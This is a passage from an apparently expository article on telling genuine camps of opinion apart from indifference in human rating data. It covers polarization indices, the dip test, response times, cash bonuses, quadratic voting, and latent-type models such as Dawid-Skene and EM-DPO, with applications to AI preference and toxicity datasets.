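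With α at 1, the index for the four sets is 0, 0.32, 1 and 0.50, so the narrow split (0.50) is more polarized than the flat set (0.32). With α at 0, the values are 0, 1.6, 2 and 1, which puts the flat set above the narrow split and gives the same order as variance. The two sets switch order at an α of about 0.51. The analyst's choice of α therefore determines which set counts as more polarized, and the ratings don't show which value is right. The second axiom is also open to question, because Crespo and Raventós-Pujol cite research in which extra distance hardly adds to alienation once people are far apart. They suggest dropping the axiom in such cases.

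Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, showed researchers who study polarization 15 histograms of opinions on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and asked them to rate how polarized each one was, from 0 to 100. They then used the answers of 58 experts to fit an index that counts pairs of people on opposite sides of the midpoint. The weight is 1.07 for a pair at 2 and 4, 1.35 for a pair three points apart, and 1.98 for a pair at 1 and 5. Pairs on the same side add nothing, and their best-fitting weights were zero when the index was allowed to count them.

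This index scores the four sets 0, 46, 100 and 54, with the narrow split slightly above the flat set. It typically missed the experts' average judgments by 7.6 points, compared with 11.4 for a rescaled version of A, 14.3 for Esteban and Ray's index with α at 1, and 27.9 for the standard deviation. The comparison favours the new index because the researchers chose its weights to fit these same histograms. nDFU was not fitted to them, yet Pavlopoulos and Likas found a correlation of 0.90 between it and the experts' averages.

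Koudenburg and colleagues could analyse the explanations of 44 experts. Of these experts, 77 percent mentioned clusters, 43 percent extreme positions, 39 percent distance and only 16 percent equal group sizes. Some also mentioned how strongly people hold their attitudes or whether they see the issue as moral. The researchers left these two factors out because a single histogram doesn't show either.

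### The dip test

None of these measures shows whether a second peak could be due to chance. Hartigan and Hartigan's 1985 dip test is designed to check this. It compares the data's cumulative distribution, which gives the share of values at or below each point, with the closest curve that a one-peaked distribution could have. The dip is the largest gap between the two. For 200 values, a dip above 0.037 rules out a single peak at the 5 percent level, according to *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions*. The test can be much stricter than other methods. In that study of 22,283 genes, only eight passed the dip test, while 1,596 passed the recommended cutoff for another index of bimodality.

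On a five-point scale, however, the test rejects a single peak far too easily. It is meant for continuous measurements, but ratings take only a few values, and the cumulative distribution jumps at each one. The cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution can jump only at its peak, so around every other value it differs from the ratings' curve by at least half the jump. If 200 raters answer in the proportions 10–20–40–20–10, the jumps at 2 and 4 are 0.2 each and the dip is 0.1. That is nearly three times the threshold, although the ratings have one obvious peak. The flat set also has a dip of 0.1.

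Collecting more ratings makes this worse, because the threshold shrinks but the dip statistic doesn't. Even for continuous data, the statistic's meaning depends on the sample size, so *Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025) proposes a standardized version.

One remedy is to add random noise to the ratings before looking for peaks, but then the result depends on how much noise the analyst adds. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* used this approach to count the peaks in people's repeated answers about themselves. It added less noise than an earlier study, which made it more likely to find extra peaks. It found two peaks in 4.9 percent of distributions from a scale with a few fixed points and in 7.5 percent of those from a continuous slider, a difference that may be due to chance.

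Even a perfect test for peaks would miss many camps, because two overlapping camps can form a single peak. In a 31,000-value simulation from *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, the dip test reliably detected two normally distributed groups only when their means were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. The same can happen with ratings on a five-point scale. Suppose there are two camps of 50 raters each. From the lowest rating to the highest, one camp's counts are 10–20–15–5–0 and the other's are 0–5–15–20–10. The camps' means are 2.3 and 3.7, but their combined counts are 10–25–30–25–10, which have a single peak and an nDFU of 0.

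### Toxicity ratings

Pavlopoulos and Likas used nDFU to improve programs that detect toxic comments. Developers usually train such programs on majority labels, so if two similar comments each split raters almost evenly, one may be labeled "civil" and the other "toxic". Pavlopoulos and Likas instead put comments with a high nDFU into a third class for polarized ratings, leaving only clearer cases as training examples for the other two.

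They tested the idea on comments from news sites (Civil Comments), posts from a study of raters' identities and attitudes (Attitudes), and Wikipedia discussions (Ex-Machina). The program was a simple classifier that used text features from the language model BERT. In the final comparison, it had to label every comment civil or toxic, even if "polarized" seemed more likely. The table shows its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

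| Dataset | Average raters per text | Test texts with nDFU above 0 | F1, two classes | F1, trained with a third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 6.1 | 33% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Attitudes | 5.6 | 43% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Ex-Machina | 8.4 | 53% | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The improvement was statistically significant in all three datasets but small in two of them. The ordinary two-class program also did worse on polarized comments. On Civil Comments, it ranked a random toxic comment above a random civil one 92 percent of the time when nDFU was 0 and 71 percent of the time when nDFU was above 0. The three-class program could partly predict from the text alone which comments would get polarized ratings, with F1 scores for that class between 0.46 and 0.58.

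These results show that nDFU finds comments whose majority labels are unreliable, but those comments did not necessarily divide people into camps. Civil Comments uses a four-point scale of "not toxic", "hard to say", "toxic" and "very toxic". Raters chose "hard to say" only 0.5 percent of the time, so the second point is nearly always empty. If five raters answer "not toxic" and one answers "toxic", nDFU is 0.2. With a cutoff of zero, a single dissenting or careless rater is enough for a comment to be classed as "polarized".

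Knowing who gave which rating provides better evidence of camps. Pavlopoulos and Likas looked for comments whose ratings had several peaks overall but only one within each group of raters. One such comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal human behaviour. LGBTQ raters found it toxic, but a control group did not.

### Trends in American opinion

Sociologists had used measures of shape much earlier to test the common belief that Americans were becoming more polarized. *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson, 1996) examined answers to questions that two large national surveys had repeated over about 20 years. It tested whether opinions had become more spread out, which would raise the variance, and whether they had become flatter or more two-peaked, which would lower the kurtosis. It also tested whether people's opinions on different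 issues had become more closely connected and whether pairs of social groups had moved further apart in their opinions.

It makes sense to use variance and kurtosis together because kurtosis shows whether the ratings cluster and variance shows how spread out they are. The excess kurtosis is −2 for both the wide and the narrow split and −1.3 for the flat set, so it distinguishes the splits from the flat set but not from each other. Variance distinguishes the wide split from the narrow one. If a question has only two possible answers, though, neither measure adds anything to the percentages, because every even split has the same variance and an excess kurtosis of −2, whatever the raters think.

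DiMaggio and colleagues found little evidence of growing polarization, except in attitudes toward abortion and in the differences between self-identified Republicans and Democrats. Evans (2003), in *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, repeated the analysis with newer surveys and again found little general polarization since the early 1970s.

Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids some of the difficulties of interpreting a single histogram. If respondents use the scale in the same odd way every year, that habit affects the level of each measure but may not affect the trend much. A developer with only one round of ratings per item can't make this comparison.

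### Too few raters

Many datasets have only three to five raters per item, which is too few to show the shape of opinion. If five raters each choose a point on a five-point scale at random, 1,085 of the 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely sequences of ratings give a histogram with a single peak or plateau. The other 65 percent have an nDFU above 0.

| Population from which five raters come | Chance of an nDFU above 0 |
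|---|---|
| One peak, 10–20–40–20–10 | 39% |
| Flat | 65% |
| Wide split | 94% |

A positive nDFU is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely when raters form two extreme camps as when they all click at random.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, ran into this problem when trying to trace polarization to groups of raters. In two datasets with about five or six raters per comment, they tried every possible group of at least three raters. For many comments, every group had an nDFU above 0, so no division of the raters could fully explain the polarization. They suspect that such small samples left out the raters who would have formed a coherent group, but chance scatter could have the same effect. In two datasets with roughly 70 to 120 raters per item, they always found a group with an nDFU of 0, although those items were less polarized to begin with.

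They estimate that about 20 raters per item are enough, since the measure becomes only slightly more reliable with more. Pooling ratings from several comments is not a good substitute for having enough raters on each one. Suppose women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic. Each group's ratings then have one peak on each comment but two peaks when pooled, which hides the difference between the groups.

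### Raters who use the ends of the scale

Some people habitually choose the ends of a scale and others avoid them, a difference survey researchers call response style. A rating of 5 is therefore weak evidence that a rater feels strongly. Suppose all 100 raters have an equally slight preference, half for A and half for B. If they all express it with a 2 or a 4, the ratings form the narrow split, with a variance of 1. If 60 of them, 30 on each side, choose the ends whenever they have any preference, the ratings become 30–20–0–20–30 and the variance rises to 2.8, although nobody feels more strongly.

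An analyst can look for this habit in a rater's answers to unrelated questions, but anonymous data don't show which answers came from the same rater. The middle of the scale is also ambiguous, since a 3 may come from a rater who is indifferent, torn or uninformed. As with forced choices, a single round of ratings cannot show whether raters would repeat their answers.

### Unknown distances between the points

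Calculating a variance requires treating the numbers on the scale as real distances, but the labels only give an order. The data don't show how far "much better" is from "slightly better". Koudenburg and colleagues criticize the standard deviation and A on these grounds. They argue that on an agreement scale, the step from neutral to "strongly agree" may not mean the same as the step from "disagree" to "agree", although both cover two points.

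The distances assigned between scale points can change which set of ratings has the higher variance. On the usual scale, points 1 and 5 are twice as far from the middle as points 2 and 4, and the flat set has a higher variance than the narrow split. If points 1 and 5 are less than about 1.22 times as far from the middle as points 2 and 4, the narrow split has the higher variance. Raters who see little difference between "slightly better" and "much better" might well use the scale this way.

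Measures that use only the order of the points still have some of this problem, because they depend on where raters draw the line between one point and the next. Suppose opinions are normally distributed around neutral, so there are no camps. If raters choose 3 only when they are within a tenth of a standard deviation of neutral, and choose 1 or 5 when they are more than one standard deviation away, the ratings will be about 16–30–8–30–16. Their nDFU is 0.73, so they look strongly polarized even though the opinions have a single peak. To find out how far apart the points are, researchers need information from outside the scale, such as how long people take to answer.

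## How can strength of preference be measured without rating scales?

Strength of preference also affects what people do. Someone who cares about an outcome will give up money for it, spend more of a limited budget on it, and usually recognise their favourite quickly. Researchers can observe each of these behaviours without using a rating scale.

### Adding a bonus to one option

Suppose each rater will receive the option they pick, such as a year's use of AI assistant A or B. Let L be the amount of money by which a rater prefers A, which is positive for supporters of A, negative for supporters of B and zero for raters who are indifferent. If a researcher adds a cash bonus b to option A, a rater picks A when L + b is above zero. The share of raters who pick A is therefore the share whose L is above −b.

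The researcher randomly assigns raters different bonuses, so each rater needs to give only one anonymous answer. The table shows the share of raters who pick A in four groups that each split evenly without a bonus.

| Bonus on A | All indifferent | Two camps, L = ±£1 | Two camps, L = ±£10 | L spread evenly from −£10 to £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| £0.50 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 52.5% |
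| £2 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| £5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| £12 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Indifferent raters all switch to A as soon as it carries a bonus, while the camps at ±£10 stay at 50–50 until the bonus reaches £10. The method also separates camps with strong views from camps with slight leanings, which asking the same question twice cannot do. In the last column, the share choosing A rises from 60 to 75 percent between £2 and £5, so 15 percent of those raters prefer B by an amount in that range. Bonuses on B measure how strongly A's supporters prefer A. With 200 raters for each amount, the margin of error on each share is about seven percentage points.

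Single picks are enough here because nearly everyone prefers more money to less, so money can serve the same purpose as price in Gautier and Kitamura's work. Economists treat demand similarly. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) point out that when a product's price changes, the distribution of willingness to pay minus price should simply shift by the size of the change.

By the small improvement argument, raters in inner conflict may also ignore a small bonus, so a flat response to small bonuses does not prove that there are camps. Asking the raters again may help distinguish those in conflict from firm supporters. L can also vary from day to day, in which case the results combine lasting differences between raters with changes in each rater's mood.

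A bonus for choosing one answer can measure strength of preference only if the choice has a real outcome. If a company pays annotators 50 pence extra for calling answer A better, someone who strongly prefers B may still choose A for the money, because the click changes nothing else they care about. The experiment would then measure how reluctant annotators are to lie, not how strongly they prefer B.

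### How indecision takes time

Decisions usually take longer when the options are close in value. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, give the example of Anne and Bob, who both choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today. Anne takes 5 seconds and Bob takes 10, so Anne probably has the stronger preference for waiting. In the paper's experiments on risk, delayed payments and sharing money, response times peaked where a person's other choices implied indifference. People were also more likely to reverse their slower choices when they saw the same problem again. Timing a single answer therefore provides some of the information that repeating the question would.

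The standard account of this pattern is the drift-diffusion model. It represents a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts toward A or B at an average rate v, with random fluctuations of size s. The rater picks A if the total reaches a and B if it reaches −a. A large drift represents a strong preference, and a large boundary a represents caution. The model gives:

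chance of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a lead of 2av/s². The second comes from calculating the average final total in two ways. This average equals the drift v times the mean time, and it also equals a times the chance of A minus a times the chance of B, or a × tanh(av/s²). Setting these equal and dividing by v gives the mean time, which approaches a²/s² as the drift approaches zero.

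With a and s both equal to 1, and time in arbitrary units, the results are:

| Drift toward the favourite | Chance of picking the favourite | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no favourite) | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Response times can help measure strength of preference. In a drift-diffusion model, drift represents the direction and strength of a rater's preference. Two equal camps with drifts of 2 and −2 split 50–50, as indifferent raters do, but decide in about half the time. Doubling the drift from 2 to 4 barely changes which option raters choose but nearly halves their response time, so response times remain informative even when preferences are too strong for choices to tell them apart.

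A difference in caution can produce the same averages. Indifferent raters with a boundary of 0.69 instead of 1 would also take 0.48 units on average. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating the boundary from the fastest answers. Drift has little effect over very short times, so the frequency of very fast answers depends mainly on how far away the boundary is. The paper proves that one timed pick from each anonymous rater is then enough to estimate the average drift, if all raters share a boundary.

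The average drift is zero both for indifferent raters and for equally strong opposing camps, so this estimate alone can't distinguish them. Under the same assumptions, however, each strength of preference changes the distribution of response times in a distinct way, compared with an indifferent rater who has the same boundary. The combined distribution across raters therefore determines how common each strength is. In principle, recording response times can reveal camps that can't be detected from anonymous picks alone.

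Echenique and colleagues tested their estimate of the average preference on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They compared it with the average of preferences estimated separately for each person, using a measure on which 1 is a perfect match in direction. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate scored about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them. Response times improved the estimate consistently but only slightly, because the choices alone already gave a close match.

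### When one side of an even split is faster

Some conclusions don't require the drift-diffusion model. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, assume only that stronger preferences produce faster answers, that this relationship is the same for both options, and that the distribution of preferences has no gaps. Their main theorem gives a condition under which the average preference must favour A, whatever the distribution otherwise looks like. If p is the share of picks for A, the condition is that, for every time limit t:

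p × (share of A's pickers who answered by t) ≥ (1 − p) × (share of B's pickers who answered by t)

The average preference cannot favour B if, at every time t, at least as many raters have picked A as have picked B. An answer by time t means that the rater's preference was stronger than some threshold. So if A is never behind, then for every threshold, at least as many raters favour A by that much as favour B by that much.

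Suppose 100 raters split evenly, and the picks arrive as follows:

| Time limit | Picks for A so far | Picks for B so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 30 | 10 |
| 10 seconds | 45 | 25 |
| 20 seconds | 50 | 50 |

If these proportions hold in the population, and A is also level or ahead at all the times in between, the average preference favours A even though the vote is tied. If instead both sides are equally fast throughout, the average is exactly zero. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this "revealed indifference", but the term describes the average, and two equally strong camps would qualify as well. (Camps with nobody between them would break the no-gaps condition, though a few raters in the middle would restore it.)

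To look for strongly opposed camps, an analyst can compare how quickly raters choose each side of one item with how quickly they choose each side of another. Benkert and colleagues, in the 2026 version of their paper, give a general method for working out what response times can establish under different assumptions, including whether preferences are more spread out on one item than on another. Suppose raters split evenly on both an abortion question and a choice between two nearly identical answers, and that preference strength affects response speed in the same way on both items. If, at every time limit, more raters have chosen each side of the abortion question than the corresponding side of the other item, preferences on the abortion question are more spread out. This only ranks the two items, so it doesn't show whether raters on the faster one have strong preferences or slight leanings.

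Finding the shape of opinion on a single item is harder, because it depends on exactly how time falls as strength rises. Suppose that raters on each side take anywhere from 2 to 10 seconds, with every time in between equally common, and that strength runs from 0 (indifferent, 10 seconds) to 1 (strongest, 2 seconds). The same data then fit three descriptions:

| How time falls as strength rises | Raters with a strength below 0.5 | Shape of opinion |
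|---|---|---|
| Steeply at first, then slowly: 2 + 8(1 − strength)² | 75% | One peak at indifference |
| In a straight line: 10 − 8 × strength | 50% | Flat |
| Slowly at first, then steeply: 10 − 8 × strength² | 25% | Two camps |

Benkert and colleagues show how to calculate the dividing line between these cases from the data. They construct the curve under which opinion would be flat on each side of zero. If the true curve bends more toward the first row, opinion has a single peak at indifference, and if it bends more toward the last row, it does not. An analyst who can rule out one kind of curve can therefore draw a conclusion about camps. Benkert and colleagues have not applied this test to data. The drift-diffusion model would not give a simple answer, because its mean times fall slowly near indifference, then faster, then slowly again.

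Response times can also predict how strongly a group would respond to a change such as a bonus. Raters who are nearly indifferent answer slowly and are the easiest to sway, so a group with more of them should respond more strongly. Benkert and colleagues used response times recorded before an experimental treatment to predict which of two subgroups would respond more to it, and were right in the overwhelming majority of comparisons.

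### Tests in surveys

Most evidence that strong preferences produce fast answers comes from laboratories. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, tested whether this holds in an online survey of about 8,000 people. They asked seven questions about happiness, preferences, trust and politics, offering two possible answers in one version and three in another. They then asked people to refine their answers, for example from "rather happy" to "very happy" or "moderately happy".

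On average, people who gave the more extreme follow-up answer had answered the first question faster. This held in all 28 comparisons, 25 of which were statistically significant at the 1 percent level. The result supports using response times as a sign of strength of preference, though the follow-up answers used to check them are also self-reports.

The version with three answers was less useful for comparing groups. A fast middle answer has no clear meaning, because someone in the middle category who moves away from "unhappy" also moves closer to "happy". Liu and Netzer could not establish any group differences with three answers, but they could often rank the groups' averages with two. They suggest that recording response times may be more valuable than offering more categories.

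In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) adapted the theorem to surveys in which each person answers once. At every time limit, they subtract the share of a group that has picked B so far from the share that has picked A. If the result stays above zero, the group prefers A on average. If one group's result stays above another's, the first group prefers A more strongly.

The first test of this method involved 1,102 people in the UK and used questions with known or expected answers. When two lines differed in length by 2 percent, 49 percent of people identified the longer one, and the method found no "preference" for either. It found a preference for the longer line when the difference was 4, 6, 8 or 10 percent. It usually detected that a larger difference produced a stronger response, but not when the two differences were adjacent, such as 4 and 6 percent.

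In another part of the survey, the researchers asked people whether they would share £4 with each of 20 charities and political parties. They compared those who had rated an organisation above the median with those who had rated it below. For 13 of the organisations, they found using the method that people who gave higher ratings had a stronger preference for donating. They found no significant difference for the other seven.

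In a second survey, 1,202 people answered 22 policy questions, and the researchers compared groups such as women and men or people with higher and lower incomes. The response-time method gave the same result as an ordinary comparison of percentages on 13 questions. On two others, only the response-time method showed a difference. One policy would have raised the respondent's income by £2,500 and lowered the national average by £5,000. Among richer respondents, 33 percent supported it, compared with 29 percent of poorer ones. That difference was not significant, but the response times indicated that richer people opposed the policy less strongly.

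On the remaining seven questions, only the percentages differed significantly. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suspect that some respondents gave the socially acceptable answer instead of their own. But the method's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a real difference can fail to meet it. Gender quotas were supported by 36 percent of women and 25 percent of men, but the method showed no significant difference after the researchers excluded the fastest 5 percent of answers. It would have shown one if they had excluded the fastest 12 percent.

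These surveys test whether response times reveal a group's average preference and its strength, but not whether they can identify two camps. If raters split evenly and both sides answer equally fast, each side has the same number of answers within any time limit. The difference is therefore always zero, whether the raters are indifferent or strongly opposed. The sum does give information about camps, because it shows how many people answered quickly in either direction.

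### Reading time, personal speed and careless raters

Comparing two long answers takes much longer than comparing two lines, and most of that time may go into reading. Suppose indifferent raters need 10 seconds to decide after reading and strong supporters need 4.8. If reading times have a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the difference in average time between two groups of 50 has a standard error of 4 seconds from reading alone. An observed gap of 5.2 seconds could then easily be due to chance.

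Echenique and colleagues show how to remove reading time if it is the same for everyone, but they leave the more realistic case where it varies to future work. A partial remedy is to compare items of similar length and difficulty.

People also differ in how fast they read, think and click. Liu and Netzer correct for this by comparing each person's response time with the time they took to state their marital status, a question that requires little thought. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by one rater. It then trains a reward model to give larger score differences to the pairs that the rater judged faster. In simulations, this method matched the performance of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61 to 83 percent as much data.

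Those response times were artificial. In their experiment with language models, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators to measure strength of preference. This measure can't distinguish indifference from polarized disagreement, because two camps with strong views agree as little as raters who guess.

Careless raters are a more serious problem because they answer quickly and have no preference. If the options appear on random sides, their clicks split evenly between A and B, which can look the same as two camps with strong views who also answer quickly. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani discard answers that took less than a second and then the fastest 5 percent of the rest, but this may also remove some of the strongest preferences. Asking the question again is a better way to separate careless raters from people with strong views.

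Indifferent raters can also respond quickly, for example when they see at once that two answers differ only by a comma. The drift-diffusion model instead predicts a long search for a difference. Because the model's drift depends only on the net preference, it also treats a torn rater like an indifferent one, and a slow response can come from either.

Researchers have begun to use response times in AI training despite these problems. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses them to learn preferences from fewer choices, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses them to adapt a reward model to raters it has not encountered before. Recording response times takes almost no effort, but Echenique and colleagues note that the standard preference datasets for language models don't include them.

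### Spending a limited budget of votes

Quadratic voting measures strength of preference by making each rater choose how to spend a fixed number of credits across several questions. Casting n votes on one question costs n² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each extra vote costs more than the last.

Under quadratic prices, raters get the most value from their credits by casting votes in proportion to how strongly they care about each question. For example, a rater with 100 credits who cares about two questions in the ratio 3 to 4 should cast 6 votes on one and 8 on the other, which costs 6² + 8² = 100 credits. If every vote cost one credit instead, the same rater would do best by spending the whole budget on the question they cared about most.

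Suppose a question is one of several on the ballot and its votes add up to zero:

| 100 raters | Votes on this question | Total votes | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | None | 0 | 0 |
| Two camps, slight leanings | 50 cast 1 for A, 50 cast 1 for B | 0 | 100 |
| Two camps, strong views | 50 cast 8 for A, 50 cast 8 for B | 0 | 6,400 |

The difference between the groups shows up in the credits spent but not in the total, so an organiser who publishes only the winning option and its margin loses this information. Raters who are torn may also cast no votes, because they don't know which side to support.

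Unlike a rating scale, the budget limits how often a rater can choose the extremes. With 100 credits and ten questions, a rater who wants to vote equally strongly on everything can cast only 3 votes on each. But the number of votes a rater casts on one question also depends on the other questions on the ballot. If the rater who cast 6 and 8 votes cared three times as much about the first question, they would do best to cast about 9 votes on it and 4 on the second. Their support on the second question would appear to halve, even though their feelings about it had not changed. Results from two ballots are therefore comparable only if the other questions are the same or equally important to the raters.

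The proportional rule also assumes that raters report honestly. If the vote decides something, a rater may save credits on a question that their side is sure to win and spend them where the result is close. If it decides nothing, raters lose nothing by misreporting, and one who hopes to impress policymakers may exaggerate one cause. Groups can gain by coordinating, since one person needs 64 credits to cast 8 votes, but two people casting 4 each need only 32 in total. One person with several accounts can do the same, which is a risk on anonymous annotation platforms.

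Raters can manipulate the other methods too. Those who expect to negotiate over compensation may refuse a bonus they would otherwise accept, and those who know that fast answers count for more can click faster.

### Can strengths be compared between people?

Each method puts strengths of preference on a common scale, but they are comparable only if the scale's assumption holds. Using a bonus, for example, assumes that a pound is worth the same to everyone. Suppose that 50 raters prefer A by £10 and 50 prefer B by £20. The average preference favours B by £5. But if B's supporters are richer and a pound is worth a quarter as much to them, adjusting for this makes the average favour A.

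Response times require a similar assumption. Echenique and colleagues argue that response times can provide the comparable measure of strength needed to average preferences, but their method assumes that everyone has the same decision boundary. If one camp is more cautious, its members will answer more slowly even if they care just as much. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also acknowledge that their results require units of preference to be comparable between people. Correcting for each person's usual speed helps with differences in reading and clicking, but it can't establish that two people who decide equally fast care equally.

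Quadratic voting gives every rater the same budget of credits, so everyone's total measured strength is equal. A rater who cares mildly about two questions, with strengths of 3 and 4, casts the same votes as one who cares ten times as much about both. The credits show which question matters more to each rater, but not which rater cares more overall.

Telling indifference from two opposed camps doesn't require a full comparison of preference strength between people, because zero means no preference on everyone's scale. A rater who switches their choice for a penny is close to indifferent, whether rich or poor, while one who turns down a substantial bonus for switching either has a clear preference or is torn between the options. An analyst can therefore find evidence of two camps without knowing which cares more. The analyst needs a common unit only to weigh one camp's preferences against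 the other's, which also raises the moral question of whether strength should count at all.

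## Can camps be found from answers across many items?

Bonuses, timers and voting budgets have to be in place before raters answer, so they can't be added to an existing dataset. Such a dataset may contain only picks, but it often records who made each one, and most raters judge more than one item. If there are two camps, raters in the same camp will agree with each other across many items, whereas raters who are guessing will not.

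The 100 raters could split evenly on each of 20 items because everyone is guessing or because the same two camps of 50 oppose each other every time. If everyone is guessing, two raters typically agree on about 10 items, give or take two, and a particular pair has about a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing on all 20. If there are two camps, 2,450 of the 4,950 possible pairs agree on all 20 items and the other 2,500 agree on none. The average pair agrees about half the time in both cases, so an agreement statistic for the whole group can't distinguish them, and the analyst has to look at which raters agree with which.

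### One truth and raters of varying accuracy

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way of combining labels that assumes every item has one true answer, which some raters find more often than others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the founding models of crowdsourcing. The original model uses a table of error rates for each rater, but a simpler version uses a single accuracy score. In that version, the analyst starts with the majority answer to each item and calculates how often each rater matched it. The analyst then recounts the votes, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. This is an example of expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating unknown facts (here, the true answers) and updating the model (here, the raters' accuracy scores).

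Here are six raters in two camps, who agree on three items and disagree on the other three:

| Raters | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | A | A | B | B |
| 4, 5 and 6 | A | B | A | B | A | A |

The vote is tied on items 4 to 6, so at first all six raters appear to be about 75 percent accurate. If one camp's estimated accuracy is even slightly higher, its votes count for more on the tied items, which raises its estimated accuracy further. A small lead roughly quadruples with each round, and the procedure ends with one camp at 100 percent and the other at 50 percent. Under the model, the data are about 300 times more probable with these accuracies than with 75 percent for everyone. The fit is equally good whichever camp is rated at 100 percent, and a seventh rater who joined either camp would determine which one is.

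A rater who tossed a coin would also be 50 percent accurate. The three raters in the losing camp therefore appear to be guessing, although they answer as consistently as those in the winning camp.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) explains why this mistake is easy to make. A rater whose labels are far from the group's average is statistically biased, but may know more about the subject than the other raters, for instance because they belong to the community that a comment attacks. The paper cites interviews in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise, and a study in which aggregated labels agreed disproportionately with those of white annotators.

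### Is there a single answer key?

Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s to study what members of a culture know, offers a way to check the assumption of one truth. In its simplest form, each rater i either knows the shared answer to a question, with probability dᵢ, or guesses between two options. Two raters always agree if both know the answer, and otherwise agree half the time:

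chance that i and j agree = dᵢdⱼ + (1 − dᵢdⱼ)/2

Doubling this chance and subtracting 1 removes the effect of guessing and leaves dᵢdⱼ, the product of the two raters' competences. If the theory is right, one number per rater explains the whole table of agreements between raters. Analysts test this with the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the agreement each independent pattern accounts for. By a common rule of thumb, the raters share one answer key if the largest eigenvalue is at least three times the second largest and no rater's estimated competence is negative.

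The six raters fail this test. Their corrected agreement is 1 within a camp and 0 between camps, so the two largest eigenvalues are both 3, one for each camp.

The condition about negative competence matters when camps disagree on every item. For the two camps of 50 that oppose each other on 20 items, corrected agreement is 1 within a camp and −1 between camps. A single pattern explains all these values, so the largest eigenvalue is 100 and the rest are 0. But half of the raters have a competence of −1, which is impossible for someone who either knows the answer or guesses. If all 100 raters guess instead, no eigenvalue stands out from the rest.

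Crowdsourcing researchers later built several answer keys into their models. Welinder and others (2010) let each worker weigh the features of an image differently, and they call a group of workers with similar weights a school of thought. Tian and Zhu (2012) also allow a task to have several reasonable answers when they estimate how reliable workers are.

### Sorting raters into types

Another approach assumes that each rater belongs to one of a few hidden types and estimates both the types and their members. Chidambaram and colleagues do this for language models with a method called EM-DPO, which combines EM with direct preference optimization. The method trains one language model per type and alternates between two steps:

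- **Assign raters to types.** For each rater and type, multiply the type's estimated share of the population by the chances that its model gives to each of the rater's picks. Dividing by the total over all types gives the probability that the rater belongs to that type.
- **Update the types.** Train each type's model on everyone's picks, weighted by these probabilities, and set the type's share to the average probability.

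One pick per rater is weak evidence of the rater's type, even when the model for each type is already known. For example, if two types are equally common and disagree about five pairs of answers, the first type might have a 70 percent chance of picking the option it favours in each pair, and the second type a 30 percent chance of picking that option. A rater who picks the first type's favoured option in one pair then has a 70 percent chance of belonging to the first type. A rater who does so in all five pairs has a 98.6 percent chance.

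If a rater guesses and three of the five picks happen to match the first type, the method gives the rater a 70 percent chance of belonging to it. The method spreads raters who guess across the camps unless the analyst adds a type for people who have no preference.

The earlier experiment with simulated personalities used one answer per user. In another test, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each user gave answers to 32 questions, drawn from their country's results, and EM-DPO had to find the four groups without data on anyone's country. The table shows how often the resulting models predicted the preferences of each country's users. Where a method produced several models, the researchers used the one that suited the country best.

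| Training method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Separate models, true countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO did better than a single model for two countries and worse for the other two. It raised the average margin by which the models favoured the preferred answer, from 0.61 to 0.85 for Britain and from 1.19 to 1.62 for Pakistan, but even knowing everyone's country hardly improved accuracy. Country may not have been the most important division. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) found that 58 to 88 percent of the variation in political attitudes lies within countries. The simulation could not contain camps within countries, because it drew a user's answer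 to each question separately from the national results.

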